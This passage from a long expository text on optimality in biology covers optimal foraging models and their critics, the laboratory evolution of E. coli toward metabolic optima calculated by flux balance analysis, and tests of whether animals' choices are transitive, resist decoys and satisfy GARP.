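Nonacs surveyed tests of the theorem's numerical predictions and found 26 that allowed him to compare observed stays with predicted ones. The two matched in three tests. Animals mostly stayed longer than predicted in 19 and mostly left earlier in two, and both errors were about equally common in the other two. Sunfish in ponds stayed 4 to 157 percent longer than predicted, depending on the conditions. Nonacs argued that random errors would not fall so consistently in one direction, so the theorem must leave out something important.

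He proposed that it leaves out predators and the animal's own condition. To see what difference they make, he simulated a forager that searches patches, each with 4, 8 or 12 prey hidden among 20 places. Its energy reserves rise when it catches prey and fall with every time step, and it starves if they reach zero. In the basic version, some patches contain ambush predators. A forager that has survived in a patch for a while is probably in one without a predator, so its risk of death falls the longer it stays. Moving to another patch exposes it to danger on the way and again on arrival.

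Nonacs calculated the best decision for every combination of reserves, remaining prey and risk, working backward from the last time step. He did this for three currencies: long-term survival, food delivered to offspring, and matings. He then simulated 20,000 foragers that followed this policy and 20,000 that followed the marginal value theorem. The table shows the second group's performance as a percentage of the first group's.

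| Conditions | Survival | Offspring | Matings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambush predators, so risk falls during a stay | 21% | 78% | 45% |
| Constant risk in patches, extra risk in travel | 78% | 96% | 84% |
| Constant risk in patches, no extra risk in travel | 98% | 99% | 91% |

The theorem works well when staying and leaving are equally dangerous. With ambush predators, a forager that maximizes its energy intake moves around far too much. The best policy never had shorter stays than the theorem's in all three types of patch, and it usually had longer ones. Stays also depended on the forager's reserves, and well-fed foragers generally searched patches more thoroughly before leaving. This last result fits one of the experiments in the survey, in which blue jays stayed too long in empty patches and stayed even longer when they had been fed beforehand.

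The simulations also suggest that selection on how long animals stay in a patch can be strong even where the energy curve is nearly flat, because a long stay that reduces an animal's food intake by 4 percent may greatly improve its chance of survival.

Nonacs's account is plausible, but his simulations show only a possible cause of the overstaying. Many of the experiments took place in laboratories without predators, so his explanation requires that the animals kept using a rule of thumb from more dangerous places, much as fig wasps seem to keep using theirs in figs with the wrong neighbors. Imprecise timing could also explain some of the smaller errors, since an animal with poor timing should aim to leave late, but it could hardly explain a stay 157 percent too long. A better test would compare species hunted mainly by ambush predators with species hunted by roaming predators. If Nonacs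 is right, the first group should overstay more.

### Which foods to ignore

The prey-choice model concerns an animal that meets foods one at a time and cannot search while it is handling one. Each food has an energy value *e* and a handling time *h*, the minutes needed to catch and eat it. The ratio *e*/*h* is its profitability. Suppose food 1 is the more profitable and takes *s* minutes of searching to find. An animal that eats only food 1 gains *e*₁/(*s* + *h*₁) per minute. When it comes across food 2, it should eat it only if

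*e*₂/*h*₂ > *e*₁/(*s* + *h*₁)

As with patches, an animal should turn down any food that yields less per minute than its average rate, because it would gain more by spending those minutes looking for better food.

For example, a bird might find a beetle after every 8 minutes of searching and take 4 minutes to eat it. If each beetle provides 12 units of energy, the bird gains 1 unit per minute. A seed that provides 4 units and takes 5 minutes to open provides only 0.8 per minute, so the bird should ignore seeds. This is true however common seeds are, because their abundance does not appear in the formula. If the bird found a seed for every minute of searching and opened them all, its intake would fall to 0.85 units per minute. But if beetles became so scarce that finding one took more than 11 minutes, the bird should start eating seeds.

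The model's three main predictions are that animals prefer more profitable foods, that how common a food is does not affect whether they ignore it, and that they always take or always ignore a given food. According to Stephens, even a critic of the approach found that the first prediction held in over 75 percent of relevant studies. Results for the second were mixed. Experiments have consistently contradicted the third, but the model makes that prediction only if it allows no variability in the animal's choices.

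In a classic experiment described in *The Effects of a Competitor on the Foraging Behaviour*, shore crabs with unlimited mussels chose sizes close to the calculated optimum. As mussels of those sizes ran out, the crabs increasingly took larger and smaller ones. In *Are great tits (Parus major) really optimal foragers?*, Berec, Krivan and Berec (2003) offered the birds two kinds of mealworm on a conveyor belt, in random order and at four different rates. The results fit the optimal foraging model less well. The birds took the more profitable kind in 95 percent of cases, but in 77 percent of cases their treatment of the other kind did not differ statistically from always taking it. The model predicts that they will ignore the less profitable kind once the better one comes often enough.

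In 2001, the ecologists Andrew Sih and Bent Christensen reviewed tests of the model and found that it did worse when the prey could move. *Increasing availability of palatable prey induces predator-dependence* summarizes their two explanations. First, researchers often start timing after the predator has caught its prey, which leaves out the chase. If the beetle in the example takes 11 minutes to chase and 4 to eat, its profitability falls from 3 to 0.8, no better than the seed's. Second, what a predator eats depends largely on which prey it can catch, so its diet is weak evidence of its preferences. A hawk that eats mostly slow pigeons may have attacked fast ones just as often.

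Both explanations imply that the model should do well with prey that could move but rarely escape. *Near-Optimal Foraging in the Pacific Cicada Killer Sphecius convallis Patton* makes this argument about wasps that hunt cicadas, which rely on camouflage and are easy to catch if they fly. In a related species, large wasps took large cicadas significantly more often than expected, as one would predict if they were choosing more valuable prey. This supports the explanation, although the prediction is again only about the direction of the effect, not its size.

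### Whether the models can fail

In 1977, Pyke, Ronald Pulliam and Charnov concluded in their review *Optimal foraging* that the available data supported the simple models reasonably well. In 1986, Stephens and the zoologist John Krebs found only 11 clear numerical fits in 125 studies of patches and prey. About 64 percent of those studies had not set out to test numerical predictions, so a fairer proportion is 11 out of roughly 45, which is still low. In 2019, Pyke concluded that the theory had succeeded with qualitative predictions but less so with quantitative ones.

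Critics thought modelers were protecting the theory from these failures. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin argued in 1979 that when one adaptive explanation fails, biologists replace it with another without asking whether the trait is an adaptation at all. UC Santa Cruz's *Optimal Foraging and Adaptational Hypotheses*, a page of course notes, calls their picture of this research a caricature but credits their critique with forcing the field to examine itself.

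Pierce and Ollason (1987), in *Eight Reasons Why Optimal Foraging Theory Is a Complete Waste of Time*, argued that one can always find, after the fact, some function that an animal's behavior maximizes. They compared models revised to fit the data to ancient astronomy, which kept adding circles to the planets' orbits around the Earth. One of their examples was Cowie's study of great tits. They thought he should have measured experimentally the energy the birds used in traveling and searching, instead of accepting the improved fit. They also pointed out that poor data are more likely to agree with a model. This is a serious problem for any study that counts "no significant difference" as a success, because a small enough sample will nearly always give that result.

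Stephen Stearns and Paul Schmid-Hempel replied in the same issue, accepting some of Pierce and Ollason's complaints about how researchers analyze foraging but arguing that the pair were attacking a straw man. Nonacs and Dill (1993) gave a more useful answer in *Is Satisficing an Alternative to Optimal Foraging Theory?*, arguing that optimization is a way of building models and that each model can fail independently of the others. This answers the critics only if the revised models predicted something new.

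In Nonacs and Dill's experiment, ant colonies chose between a safe patch with poor food and a dangerous patch with richer food. The difference in calories explained only 8 percent of the variation in how much the colonies used the dangerous patch. The researchers had separately measured how much brood a colony could raise on each diet, and that difference in growth explained 82 percent. Colonies used the two patches equally at about the point where the extra growth made up for the workers they lost. Because growth was measured separately, it could have explained the colonies' choices as poorly as calories did.

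Another revised model predicts that young animals feed where the risk of death per unit of growth is lowest. Nonacs reports that it accurately predicted where young fish of several species would feed, although in his simulations it did little better than the marginal value theorem.

Stephens describes an experiment with juncos, which are small songbirds, that closely resembles the earlier example of the bird and its two bushes. The juncos chose between a fixed amount of food and a variable amount. Those with enough food to maintain their weight preferred the fixed amount, while underfed birds preferred the variable one, as expected if they were minimizing their risk of getting too little food.

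The critics were therefore right about Cowie's correction, which relied on energy expenditure he had not measured. But they were wrong that no revision could be tested, since the ant experiment rejected one currency and supported another. Nonacs and Dill, like Maynard Smith, do not think such experiments test whether animals are optimal in general.

### Good enough instead of best

A more radical revision replaces maximization with "satisficing," the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling on an option that meets a minimum requirement. Nonacs and Dill objected that any animal still alive has met its minimum requirements, so satisficing can explain whatever it does. Carmel and Ben-Haim (2005) tried to fix this in *Info-Gap Robust-Satisficing Model of Foraging Behavior* with a model whose predictions could be shown to be wrong.

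The animal in their model has estimates of how much food it can get in its current patch and elsewhere, but it doesn't know how wrong they are. It needs a certain amount to survive, and it chooses the option that would still provide that amount under the largest proportional error in the estimates. Suppose it has 100 minutes left and expects 4 units per minute if it stays or 5 if it moves, and that moving uses up 60 units. The expected net gain is 440 units from moving and 400 from staying, so an animal that maximizes its expected gain moves. But if the animal needs only 200 units, it can survive a rate 50 percent below its estimate by staying and only 48 percent below by moving, so it stays. If it needs 300, the figures are 25 percent for staying and 28 percent for moving, so it moves.

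An animal with modest needs should therefore stay in a patch longer than the marginal value theorem predicts. Carmel and Ben-Haim checked this, their model's main testable prediction, against 26 studies. Animals stayed significantly longer than the theorem predicts in 19 studies, matched it in four and fit neither model in three. Carmel and Ben-Haim concluded that most of the evidence favored their model.

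This conclusion is too strong. Nonacs had already used 24 of the 26 studies, so the pattern was known before the model existed, and his account of predators also explains it. Carmel and Ben-Haim also could not measure how much food the animals needed. They inferred from the animals' good living conditions that the requirement was low, so the model predicted longer stays but not how much longer. The model also still involves maximization, because the animal chooses the option that lets it survive the largest error. Pyke accordingly discusses it alongside other models in which animals minimize their chance of going short of food.

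Experiments could separate the two explanations of overstaying. If uncertainty is the cause, animals should overstay less as they learn what the patches contain, even if nothing about predators changes. In one study in Nonacs's survey, parasitic wasps spent too much time on a poorer patch, but less so as they gained experience. This suggests that uncertainty is the cause, but it would also fit an animal that maximizes its intake and has to sample the patches before it knows which is better.

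## Bacteria evolved in the laboratory toward a calculated optimum

Biologists can set the conditions in which bacteria evolve, calculate the optimum beforehand and watch for hundreds of generations. They can also freeze the ancestors and later compare them with their descendants. When they study wasps or great tits, selection has already happened, and they have to infer the conditions. Most of the work with bacteria uses *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium.

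### Calculating the best use of food

A bacterium turns food into new cells through a large network of chemical reactions. Flux balance analysis calculates the best use of that network. A flux is the rate at which a reaction runs, and the method has four steps:

1. List the known reactions, with the amount of each substance that they use up or produce.
2. Require every substance inside the cell to balance, so that the cell produces it exactly as fast as it uses it.
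3. Limit how fast the cell can take up food and oxygen.
4. Among all the sets of fluxes that remain, find the one with the fastest growth.

Suppose a cell takes up 9 units of sugar an hour and has only three reactions. Respiration turns 1 sugar and 5 oxygen into 20 units of energy. Fermentation turns 1 sugar into 5 units of energy and some acetate, which the cell excretes. Growth turns 1 sugar and 10 units of energy into 1 unit of cell material. If *r*, *f* and *g* are the three fluxes, sugar and energy balance when

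*r* + *f* + *g* = 9 and 20*r* + 5*f* = 10*g*

Together these give *g* = 3 + *r*, so the cell should respire as much as it can. With plenty of oxygen, the best fluxes are *r* = 3, *f* = 0 and *g* = 6, and the cell uses 15 units of oxygen. If only 10 units can enter, the best fluxes are *r* = 2, *f* = 2 and *g* = 5, and the cell excretes acetate. The calculation predicts growth, oxygen use and waste without any data on how the enzymes work.

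Real models apply the same arithmetic to far more reactions. The model that Harcombe, Delaney and colleagues (2013) used in *The Ability of Flux Balance Analysis to Predict Evolution of Central Metabolism* has 2,382 reactions and 1,668 substances. They note that the method cannot predict how fast a cell takes up food, so researchers have to measure the uptake rate and put it into the model. Maximizing growth at a given uptake is the same as maximizing yield, the amount of cell material per unit of food. In the example, the best yield is two thirds whether the cell takes up 9 units of sugar an hour or 90, provided the oxygen supply increases in proportion.

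### Forty days on glycerol

Ibarra, Edwards and Palsson (2002) tested such predictions in *Escherichia coli K-12 undergoes adaptive evolution*. They grew one strain on five foods and measured how much food and oxygen it took up. Each food has a best ratio of oxygen to food (15 to 9 in the example). On malate, succinate and acetate, the bacteria were at the best ratio from the start. Over 500 to 1,000 generations, their growth rate rose by about a fifth, but the ratio stayed at the predicted value.

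Glycerol was the interesting case because the strain used it poorly at first. The researchers kept moving cells to fresh medium before the food ran out, so the population never stopped growing. In 40 days, or about 700 generations, the growth rate rose from 0.23 to 0.55 per hour, which shortened the doubling time from three hours to about 76 minutes. The bacteria ended up close to the optimum the model had predicted, and the researchers had not adjusted the model to fit. A second population took a different route to nearly the same end point. A third, which evolved at a higher temperature, also ended where the model predicted. When the first two populations evolved for another 300 generations, their growth did not change.

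This is better evidence than most of the foraging studies provide, because the numerical prediction came first and the ancestor clearly failed to meet it. But the model predicted how efficiently the bacteria would use glycerol, not that their growth rate would double. The plateau was also not the fastest growth possible. *Cumulative Number of Cell Divisions as a Meaningful Timescale* (2011) describes later experiments in which glycerol populations leveled off at 0.64 per hour, while others treated with a mutation-causing chemical reached 0.74. The model takes uptake as given, so it could fit either rate.

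Populations can also reach the same outcome by different means. In *Parallel adaptive evolution cultures of Escherichia coli lead to convergent growth phenotypes*, Fong, Joyce and Palsson (2005) found that separate populations on the same food evolved similar growth but differed in which genes they used and how much.

### The price of digesting lactose

Dekel and Alon (2005) made a much narrower prediction in *Optimality and evolutionary tuning of the expression level of a protein*, about how much of a protein *E. coli* would evolve to make. To live on lactose, the sugar in milk, *E. coli* needs one protein to bring it into the cell and another to split it. Without lactose, these proteins don't help the cell and they slow its growth.

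To measure how much making the proteins slows growth, Dekel and Alon removed the lactose and switched on the genes with an artificial chemical. Full production slowed growth by about 4.5 percent. To measure the benefit, they added lactose at various concentrations. When lactose was plentiful, cells at full production grew about 10 percent faster than cells without the proteins. The best amount of protein for a given lactose concentration is the amount at which the growth lost by making a little more would equal the growth gained.

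For example, let *Z* be the amount of protein, with *Z* = 1 for full production. Suppose the cost is 2*Z* + 2*Z*² percent of the growth rate and the benefit is *bZ* percent, where *b* is larger when there is more lactose. Growth is then fastest at

*Z*\* = (*b* − 2)/4

A cell should make no protein if *b* is 2 or less, half the full amount if *b* is 4, and the full amount if *b* is 6.

Dekel and Alon then let populations evolve at fixed lactose concentrations, moving a hundredth of each culture to fresh medium every day. According to *Metabolism at Evolutionary Optimal States* (2015), the populations reached the predicted levels within 300 to 500 generations. Those without lactose stopped making the proteins.

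In an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, the lecturer calls the paper very interesting but in some ways misleading. The prediction depends on the cost rising ever more steeply with production. If the cost in the example were 4*Z*, it would still be 4 percent at full production, but the net gain would be (*b* − 4)*Z*, and the best amount would be either none or as much as the cell could make. Dekel and Alon's data support a curved cost only weakly, and later measurements by other researchers gave nearly a straight line. Dekel and Alon also considered two curves that were almost identical over the range they had measured. At high lactose concentrations, one matched the evolved populations and the other predicted up to five times the normal maximum. The lecturer suspects that there is an optimum because the benefit levels off once a cell has all the sugar it can use.

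The reason the proteins slow growth is also in doubt. According to *Understanding and mathematical modelling of cellular resource allocation in microorganisms* (2021), most of the slowdown comes from the activity of the protein that imports lactose, and little from making the proteins. A slowdown measured without lactose might therefore differ from the slowdown when lactose is present.

*Optimality and evolution of transcriptionally regulated gene expression* (2011) reports a later experiment that avoids most of these problems. The experiment used a sugar that the proteins can digest but that does not switch on their genes, and controlled the genes separately with a chemical that is not a food. This made it possible to set the amount of protein, measure growth and find the best amount directly, without assuming the shape of either curve. In constant environments, populations that began with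 the wrong amount evolved to the predicted one. The idea that selection tunes the amount of protein to its costs and benefits therefore has good support, even though the original equation for the cost was probably wrong.

### Why selection got so far

In these experiments the food and temperature stayed the same for months, and a cell's success depended almost entirely on how fast it grew. Ibarra and colleagues strengthened this dependence by never letting the food run out. If cells must wait without food before the next transfer, success also depends on survival and on how long the wait lasts. *Experimental Evolution of Yeast Reveals Trade-offs Between Early and Late Stationary Phase* (2026) reports that yeast cannot do equally well early and late in such a wait.

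Selection also had many mutations to act on. Populations took about 160 billion cell divisions to reach the plateau on glycerol. *E. coli* makes roughly one error for every ten billion letters of DNA it copies, so nearly every possible one-letter mutation should have arisen several times. *Sexual recombination and increased mutation rate expedite evolution of Escherichia coli* (2017) cites single mutations that raise fitness on glycerol by about 30 to 80 percent.

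Suppose one cell in ten million has a mutation that makes it grow 30 percent faster. Each time the other cells double, the mutant's descendants multiply by 2^1.3, so they equal the other cells in number after about 78 generations. At the pace of the glycerol experiment, this takes less than five days. A mutation that speeds growth by 1 percent would need more than 2,300 generations, over three times as long as the bacteria took to reach the plateau. So selection in a flask can remove large inefficiencies within weeks but needs much longer to remove small ones.

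### Strains that started near the optimum

Harcombe and colleagues fed bacteria sugar containing a heavy form of carbon, then traced where the carbon ended up to infer how much had flowed through each main pathway (its flux). They did this with bacteria from the longest-running evolution experiment, which Richard Lenski began in 1988 with twelve *E. coli* populations on glucose, and compared the results with published data from two shorter experiments. In the table, efficiency is the yield that the measured fluxes allow, as a percentage of the best possible yield.

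| Strain and food | Populations | Generations | Efficiency at the start | Populations that became less efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary strain on lactate | 7 | about 900 | about 80% | 0 |
| Strain lacking the *ppc* gene, on glucose | 2 | about 750 | about 90% | 0 |
| Strains lacking *pgi* or *tpi*, on glucose | 4 | 600–800 | 95% or more | 4 |
| Lenski's populations on glucose | 10 | 50,000 | above 98% | 9 |

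All nine populations that started well below the optimum moved toward it, and 13 of the 14 that started close to it moved away. Harcombe and colleagues concluded that the model can predict either a strain's initial state or the direction it will evolve, but not both.

The difference in currency explains much of this, because selection in the flasks favored fast growth while the model maximizes yield. Lenski's populations came to take up glucose 18 percent faster on average, and their efficiency fell by 0.8 percent. A mutant with both changes would grow 17 percent faster than its ancestor, so selection would favor it despite its lower efficiency. Ibarra and colleagues had seen a milder version of this. On glucose, their bacteria grew faster but excreted some acetate, and their yield was lower than the best ratio of oxygen to glucose would have given.

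The failure is smaller than "13 of 14" suggests. A strain at 98 percent of the calculated optimum has almost no room to improve, so nearly any change in its metabolism will look like a move in the wrong direction. After 50,000 generations, Lenski's populations were still at about 97 percent or higher. The prediction was nearly right about the number but wrong about the direction, the reverse of the ship and its fuel bill, where the direction was easier to predict. The measurements also covered only the central pathways. The populations produced 20 percent more dry cell weight per gram of glucose than their ancestor, so some of their improvement must have come from elsewhere.

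### Compromises among objectives

Perhaps no single objective can explain bacterial metabolism. *Multidimensional Optimality of Microbial Metabolism* (Schuetz, Zamboni and colleagues, 2012) compared 54 candidate objectives with 44 sets of fluxes measured in *E. coli*. Five objectives matched the data in some conditions, but no pair of them accounted for all the data. The best combination had three objectives: maximizing energy per unit of food, maximizing cell material per unit of food, and minimizing total flux, a rough measure of how much enzyme the cell has to make. These objectives conflict. A cell is at a Pareto optimum if it cannot do better on one of them without doing worse on another, and all 44 sets of fluxes were very close to such an optimum.

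Schuetz and colleagues chose the three objectives because they fit these data, so the close fit is not an independent test. Eight other kinds of bacteria also came close to the Pareto optimum, which is better evidence. But 19 of the 23 populations that Harcombe and colleagues evolved had moved further from it. The theory also does not predict which of the many Pareto optima a cell will occupy unless someone specifies in advance how much each objective counts.

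The bacteria were consistently a little short of the optimum. Schuetz and colleagues suggested that a cell might give up a little efficiency now to adapt quickly later. They calculated how much the fluxes would have to change if the cell's food or oxygen supply changed, and found that the actual fluxes required much smaller changes than the optimal ones.

They tested this on bacteria that had evolved for 1,000 generations with alternating glucose and acetate. The population had split into two types, one that grew fast on glucose and one that switched quickly to acetate. As predicted, the quick switchers used glucose in a way that required less adjustment when the food changed. The theory made no prediction for the other type.

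A similar split occurred in one of Lenski's populations, although he supplied only glucose as usable food. *Shaping of microbial phenotypes by trade-offs* (2024) describes one type that grows faster on glucose and excretes acetate, and another that switches to the acetate sooner once the glucose is gone. The two have coexisted for tens of thousands of generations. Lenski kept the supply constant, but the bacteria changed their own environment every day, so no single way of living there was best.

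### Moving to a new food

Bacteria that evolve in a constant environment can lose the means of responding to a different one. All twelve of Lenski's populations acquired mutations in the gene for pyruvate kinase F, an enzyme that cells normally speed up when more sugar is flowing through them. Mori, Patsalo and colleagues (2024) studied a population that had lost the working enzyme by generation 5,000. In *Proteome partitioning constraints in long-term laboratory evolution*, they report that after 40,000 generations fewer of its other enzymes were inactive, which left room for proteins that speed up growth. They propose that losing pyruvate kinase F caused this change, because partly processed sugar builds up and keeps the earlier enzymes active. A simplified model shows that this could happen, but they have not shown that it happened in the bacteria. They think the loss helps when the bacteria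 have a steady supply of glucose, are unsure whether it helps on other foods, and expect it to weaken the cell's control over which foods it uses.

Lenski's populations became worse at growing on some other foods, but less than one might expect. *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation* (2014) attributes most of the decline to mutations that damaged pathways the bacteria no longer used, rather than to trade-offs with growth on glucose. Selection cannot remove such damage if it does not reduce fitness in the flask. The researchers could not predict the changes well from how closely a food's metabolism resembled that of glucose, even with flux balance analysis.

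Much shorter experiments give similarly unpredictable results. In *Convergent genetic adaptation of Escherichia coli in minimal media* (2024), populations evolved for 300 generations on either glucose or galactose. How well they grew on that sugar did not predict how well they would grow on a similar one.

Bacteria can often readapt. *Conserved rod-to-spherical shape transitions in Escherichia coli through primordial experimental adaptations* (2026) describes six populations that evolved on an unfamiliar nutrient for about 1,000 generations and then on glucose again for 500, during which their fitness rose quickly. The researchers concluded that the bacteria had kept their ability to use glucose. But the fitness gains came under renewed selection, so they are weak evidence of how well the bacteria grew on their first day back on glucose.

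Some of the mutations that helped bacteria grow on glycerol alter RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies genes into RNA. Such mutations are common in laboratory evolution, but *Distinguishing among evolutionary and ecological processes shaping microbiome dynamics* (2025) reports that this enzyme is nearly identical across natural populations. Mutations that bring a population to its optimum in a flask are therefore probably harmful in most places where *E. coli* lives.

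## Whether animals' choices are consistent

When an animal fails an outcome test, the researcher may have picked the wrong currency, as happened when ant colonies chose food by growth rather than calories. Consistency tests avoid this problem because they require only a record of the animal's choices.

Natural selection should favor consistent choices to some degree. Glimcher (2022) describes how cyclic preferences can lose someone money. A person who has a pear, and who prefers an orange to a pear, an apple to an orange and a pear to an apple, would pay a cent for each exchange. After three exchanges, they would have the original pear and three cents less. Honeybees don't face such trades, so a bee with cyclic preferences loses only by sometimes choosing the worse of two flowers, and that loss may be very small.

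Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, give another reason to expect a stable ranking. Over many generations, selection can build in values for foods based on how much they help reproduction, but it can't build in where food is today. An animal with built-in values that learns the locations for itself can use both kinds of information. It has too few offspring to learn the values by counting them. Suppose option A yields two offspring with probability 2/3 and one otherwise, and option B has those probabilities reversed. An animal that tries each option once and keeps the one that yielded more, guessing if they tie, ends up with B, the worse option, a third of the time.

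### What consistency requires

A diner who takes soup over salad, salad over fish and fish over soup violates transitivity. Independence from irrelevant options means that the choice between two options does not depend on whether a third, unchosen option is available. A diner violates it by ordering soup when the menu has only soup and salad, but switching to salad on hearing that there is also fish.

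Animals usually spread their choices across the options, so experimenters compare the share each option receives. Under one version of independence, adding an option must never raise the share of an existing one. A stricter version requires the ratio between the shares of the two original options to stay the same, but a sensible animal can violate it. Suppose a bird divides its visits evenly between a red flower and a blue one, and the experimenter adds a second, identical blue flower. The bird may split its blue visits between the two blue flowers, so that it visits the red flower twice as often as the first blue one, although its preferences have not changed.

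GARP applies to choices made under a budget. Suppose a shopper prefers more fruit to less, oranges cost $2 and apples cost $1. She spends $8 on 3 oranges and 2 apples. She could have bought 2 oranges and 4 apples, so she must like her basket at least as much as that one. Then the prices swap, and she spends $8 on 2 oranges and 3 apples. This is one apple fewer than the basket she turned down, so she must like it less than her first basket. But she could now have bought 4 oranges and 2 apples, which is her first basket plus an orange, so she must also like her second basket more than her first. Both can't be true, so her choices violate GARP.

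In general, let *x*ᵢ be the basket bought at prices *p*ᵢ, and *p*ᵢ·*x*ⱼ the cost of basket *j* at those prices. Basket *i* is revealed preferred to basket *j* if *p*ᵢ·*x*ⱼ ≤ *p*ᵢ·*x*ᵢ, meaning that the buyer of *i* could have afforded *j*. If a chain of such comparisons leads from basket 1 to basket *n*, GARP requires

*p*ₙ·*x*₁ ≥ *p*ₙ·*x*ₙ

The shopper fails because her first basket would have cost only $7 when she spent $8 on the second.

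### Cycles in bees and jays

In 1994, the biologist Sharoni Shafir tested honeybees with pairs of artificial flowers. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* describes the flowers as ranging from A, which was short with weak sugar water, to D, which was long with strong sugar water. When the two flowers were neighbors in the series, bees tended to take the shorter one, preferring A to B, B to C and C to D, but some bees preferred D to A.

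The ecologist Thomas Waite reported a similar result in gray jays in 2001. He placed one raisin 28 centimeters inside a tube, two raisins 42 centimeters inside another and three raisins 56 centimeters inside a third. A jay deep in a tube cannot watch for predators. The birds preferred one raisin to two and two to three, but they did not prefer one raisin to three.

A simple rule could produce both patterns. If a bee ignores small differences in sweetness, it will choose the shorter of two neighboring flowers. The difference in sweetness between A and D is too large to ignore, so the bee takes D. If the four flowers are worth about the same to the bee, it loses almost nothing by following this rule, and selection against the rule would be weak.

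Such cycles seem to be uncommon. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* describes violations of transitivity as relatively scarce, citing an analysis of many sets of preference data. But tests with three options are easy to pass. An animal that chooses at random within each of the three pairs will pass 75 percent of the time, because only two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. In *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive*, 36 of 40 female fish ranked three males consistently, compared with the 30 expected by chance. The difference is statistically significant but not large.

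Fruit flies passed a much harder test. *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive* (Arbuthnott, Fedina et al., 2017) found that males ranked females from ten inbred lines in a single order. If coin flips decided the choice between each of the 45 pairs of lines, such an order would appear about once in ten million attempts. The males also had more offspring with the females they preferred, so they did well on an outcome test too.

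When cycles do appear, they may come from combining choices made in different states. For example, a monkey might rank three foods A, B, C on a third of days, B, C, A on another third and C, A, B on the rest. Its choices would be consistent every day, but over a year it would choose A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each. Random fluctuations can also produce occasional cycles among foods that an animal values almost equally. *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* reports cycles in a monkey that had eaten its fill, and more consistent choices when monkeys were hungry. A full monkey has less to lose from a poor choice, which may explain the difference.

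### Decoys

Melissa Bateson, Susan Healy and Andrew Hurly tested independence in rufous hummingbirds. In one phase the birds chose repeatedly between two kinds of artificial flower, and in another they could also choose a third kind, the decoy.

| Flower | Nectar (microliters) | Sugar | Net energy gain (joules per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 15 | 40% | 81.9 |
| Competitor | 45 | 30% | 92.0 |
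| Decoy | 10 | 35% | 59.5 |

In each phase, each hummingbird chose the target or the competitor at least 150 times. The birds' preference for the competitor over the target was significantly stronger when the decoy was present. The decoy is worse than the target in both volume and sweetness, and in people such a decoy usually makes the target more attractive. The hummingbirds' preferences shifted the other way, so they probably do not share this human bias.

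*State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* offers a simpler explanation, which is that the birds may have been hungrier in the phase with the decoy. People can learn about a decoy from a description, but a hummingbird has to drink from it. The birds spent about 20 percent of their visits on the decoy. If they divided the rest evenly, a simple average gives about 81 joules per second with the decoy and 87 without it. Hungrier birds might well put more weight on energy, which would favor the competitor. The same paper reports that starlings showed a decoy effect when their energy reserves differed between conditions, but not when their reserves were the same. This shows that hunger can produce the effect, though not that it did so in the hummingbirds.

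Hunger is less likely to explain inconsistent choices by slime mold, a single-celled organism that spreads toward food and needs no training. In 2011, Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman gave it a choice between a disc with 3 percent oats in the dark and one with 5 percent oats in the light. Light harms slime mold, and it chose each disc about equally often. When they added a disc with 1 percent oats in the dark, it chose the 3 percent disc more than three times as often as the 5 percent disc. This violates even the weaker version of independence, because the 3 percent disc's share of choices rose. The slime mold's preferences did pass another test of consistency, transitivity.

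*Available and unavailable decoys in capuchin monkeys (Sapajus spp.) decision-making* cites reports of decoy effects in honeybees and dogs as well. At least one kind of decoy effect occurs outside the laboratory. Jarvis and colleagues (2026), in *A phantom decoy shifts wild forager decisions in a natural environment*, found that free-ranging animals changed their choices when they encountered an option unavailable to them.

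### Rats, pigeons and worms on a budget

Starting in the 1970s, the economists John Kagel and Raymond Battalio and the psychologist Leonard Green gave laboratory animals budgets. In one experiment, rats had a limited number of lever presses a day to spend on root beer and Collins mix, a sweet citrus drink. The researchers then raised the price of root beer by giving less of it per press, lowered the price of Collins mix, and adjusted the number of presses so that each rat could just afford its old combination. Any combination the rat could now buy with more root beer than before had also been affordable at the old prices, and the rat had not chosen it. A consistent rat would therefore not buy more root beer after the change. The rats bought less root beer and more Collins mix.

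Pigeons behaved similarly when they chose between pecking for food and resting. When the researchers reduced the food earned per peck and made up the difference with free food, the birds pecked less.

These results fit utility maximization, but they show only the direction of a change. A rat that spent half its presses on each drink, whatever the prices, would also buy less root beer when its price rose.

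*The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* describes a test of GARP on an animal with 302 neurons. The researchers clamped each worm by its middle at the border between two streams of liquid. One carried bacteria on which worms grow well, and the other carried somewhat poorer bacteria. The worm could swing its head from one stream to the other while electrodes recorded each swallow. Diluting a food was equivalent to raising its price, because each swallow then contained fewer bacteria. Across seven combinations of densities, the average choices of 203 worms did not violate GARP, either among worms with previous experience of the two foods or among those without it.

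This test was easy to pass. The researchers calculated that worms choosing at random would have passed it 87 percent of the time. A worm that could not smell and always took half its swallows from each stream would pass every time, because an even split maximizes the product of the two amounts. Each real worm also faced only one combination of densities, so no single worm could have made inconsistent choices.

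The worms did respond to the foods' relative density, though. They ate more of the better food when it was relatively dense, and mostly the poorer food when the better one was thin enough. The researchers used this response to estimate that worms would have at least a 98 percent chance of passing a harder test with eleven budgets, which they did not run. Random choosers would pass that test only 6 percent of the time.

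Worms swallow at about the same rate in both foods but bend their heads further into the stream they prefer, so they spend more time there. A food gets a larger share of swallows as its relative density rises. The researchers proved that a chooser must satisfy GARP if the share of its budget spent on a good never falls as that good becomes relatively cheaper. The shopper broke this rule by spending $6 of her $8 on oranges when they were expensive and $2 when they were cheap. A worm can follow the rule by steering, without comparing combinations of food.

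The researchers also looked for a mechanism that represents value. A sensory neuron called AWC became active when they switched the worm from the better food to the poorer one, and other work suggests that this activity cuts head bends short. But the activity did not track the utility of what the worm ate or the value of the food on offer. The researchers examined only one of the twelve pairs of sensory neurons known to respond to food, so value could be represented elsewhere.

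It is also unclear what the worms maximize. Their growth rates on the two foods are similar, at 0.50 and 0.43 per day, so a worm that maximized growth should feed entirely from the denser stream unless the densities are nearly equal. Most worms ate from both streams, perhaps because they benefit from a mixed diet or because they cannot keep their heads in one stream.

The same species chooses inconsistently in other tests. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports that worms can prefer odor A to B, B to C, and C to A, and that a third odor can reverse their preference between two others. The study traced this inconsistency to individual sensory neurons, in which one odor alters the response to a second odor more than the second alters the response to the first. Whether a worm chooses consistently therefore depends on which sensory pathways an experiment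 uses.

### Hungry animals and gambles

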